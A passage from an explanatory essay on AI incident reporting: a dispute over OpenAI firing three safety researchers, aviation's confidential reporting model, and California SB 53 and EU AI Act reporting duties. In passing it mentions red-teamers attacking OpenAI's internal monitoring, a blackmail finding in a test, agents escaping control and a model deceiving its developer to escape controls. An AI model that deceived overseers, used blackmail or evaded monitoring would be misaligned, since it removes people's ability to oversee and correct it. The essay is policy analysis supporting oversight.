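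The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Korbak wrote that the reason given for his firing was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the company's statements had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

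OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. Staff can break a real confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. Without the documents, outsiders can't judge what happened. Nothing public shows that alarming headlines led to the dismissals, although the company had been in the news all summer and had more reason than usual to worry about leaks.

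Whichever account is right, an engineer who can't tell what got three colleagues fired may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI did not cut those evaluators off altogether. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. But such an exercise needs formal permission, so it is different from an employee volunteering that something looks wrong.

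### How aviation gets people to report

Airlines faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines' pilots.

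The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA. Analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the part with the reporter's name as a dated receipt, and add the rest to a database that anyone can search. If the report points to an urgent danger, they alert the people who can fix it.

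The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, the reporter can present the receipt and avoid a fine or suspension, provided that:

- they filed the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification;
- the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.

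NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and now receives thousands. Air traffic grew and filing became easier over the same decades, so the protection doesn't explain the whole increase. Denmark is a clearer comparison. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment for the errors they reported, and journalists could request the reports under freedom of information law. A new law that year made reporting compulsory, protected most people who reported errors from punishment, and kept the reports confidential. The Danish air traffic service received about 15 reports in the year before the law and more than 900 in the first year after it.

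The Danish law changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the rise in reports came from keeping the press out. More reports also don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. Still, the rise is large enough to suggest that people had been seeing hundreds of problems and not reporting them.

The press still covers plane crashes in alarming terms, but this rarely interferes with confidential reporting. Aviation's confidentiality protections apply mainly to errors and near misses, not to accidents, which are hard to hide and which government investigators report on publicly. A frightening crash story does not deter a pilot from reporting a misread chart, because no newspaper will learn the pilot's name.

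AI companies could copy parts of aviation's incident reporting system, but anonymity would be hard to preserve. An unnamed report of a misread chart could come from any of thousands of flight crews. Only a few companies could have lost control of a swarm of advanced agents, so the source of that report would be easier to guess. Aviation's system also protects individuals from their regulator, whereas AI companies that disclose incidents face a penalty from the public. The closest equivalent would let AI companies' employees report near misses to a neutral body without fear of dismissal.

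### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act both require some incident reports. The California law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European law has different rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

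| | California | EU: most capable general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems, once those rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market regulators |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
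| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | No routine publication | No routine publication |

California exempts the reports from its public records law. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Compulsory reporting weakens the third step of the argument, because a rival with the same problem can no longer legally stay silent. If the reports are confidential, the public can't punish a company for filing one. But the public also doesn't learn what happened, and an anonymised summary gives no company a reason to be more careful than its competitors. The soft-regulator model depends on companies having that reason.

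But California's reporting duty covers only a small part of what companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026. It applies when stolen model weights or loss of control cause death or injury, when a catastrophic risk causes harm, and when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so it would not have covered the blackmail finding. The false tip injured nobody, and the Hugging Face break-in caused no known injury, so OpenAI could probably have argued that the break-in fell outside the law. The European definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but it still leaves out most results from internal tests. Publishing those results remains voluntary, and companies that do so are still penalized for it.

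California also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR, so it is unclear whether it would protect a researcher in Korbak's position.

Reporting duties also depend on a company finding the problem. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so a company that never looks for incidents has nothing to report. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026 but came to light only in August, after the company assembled records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records, though no reporting deadline required it to. Rules that required companies to search their own records, and let outsiders check how they did it, would do more to address the fifth step of the argument than a shorter deadline would.
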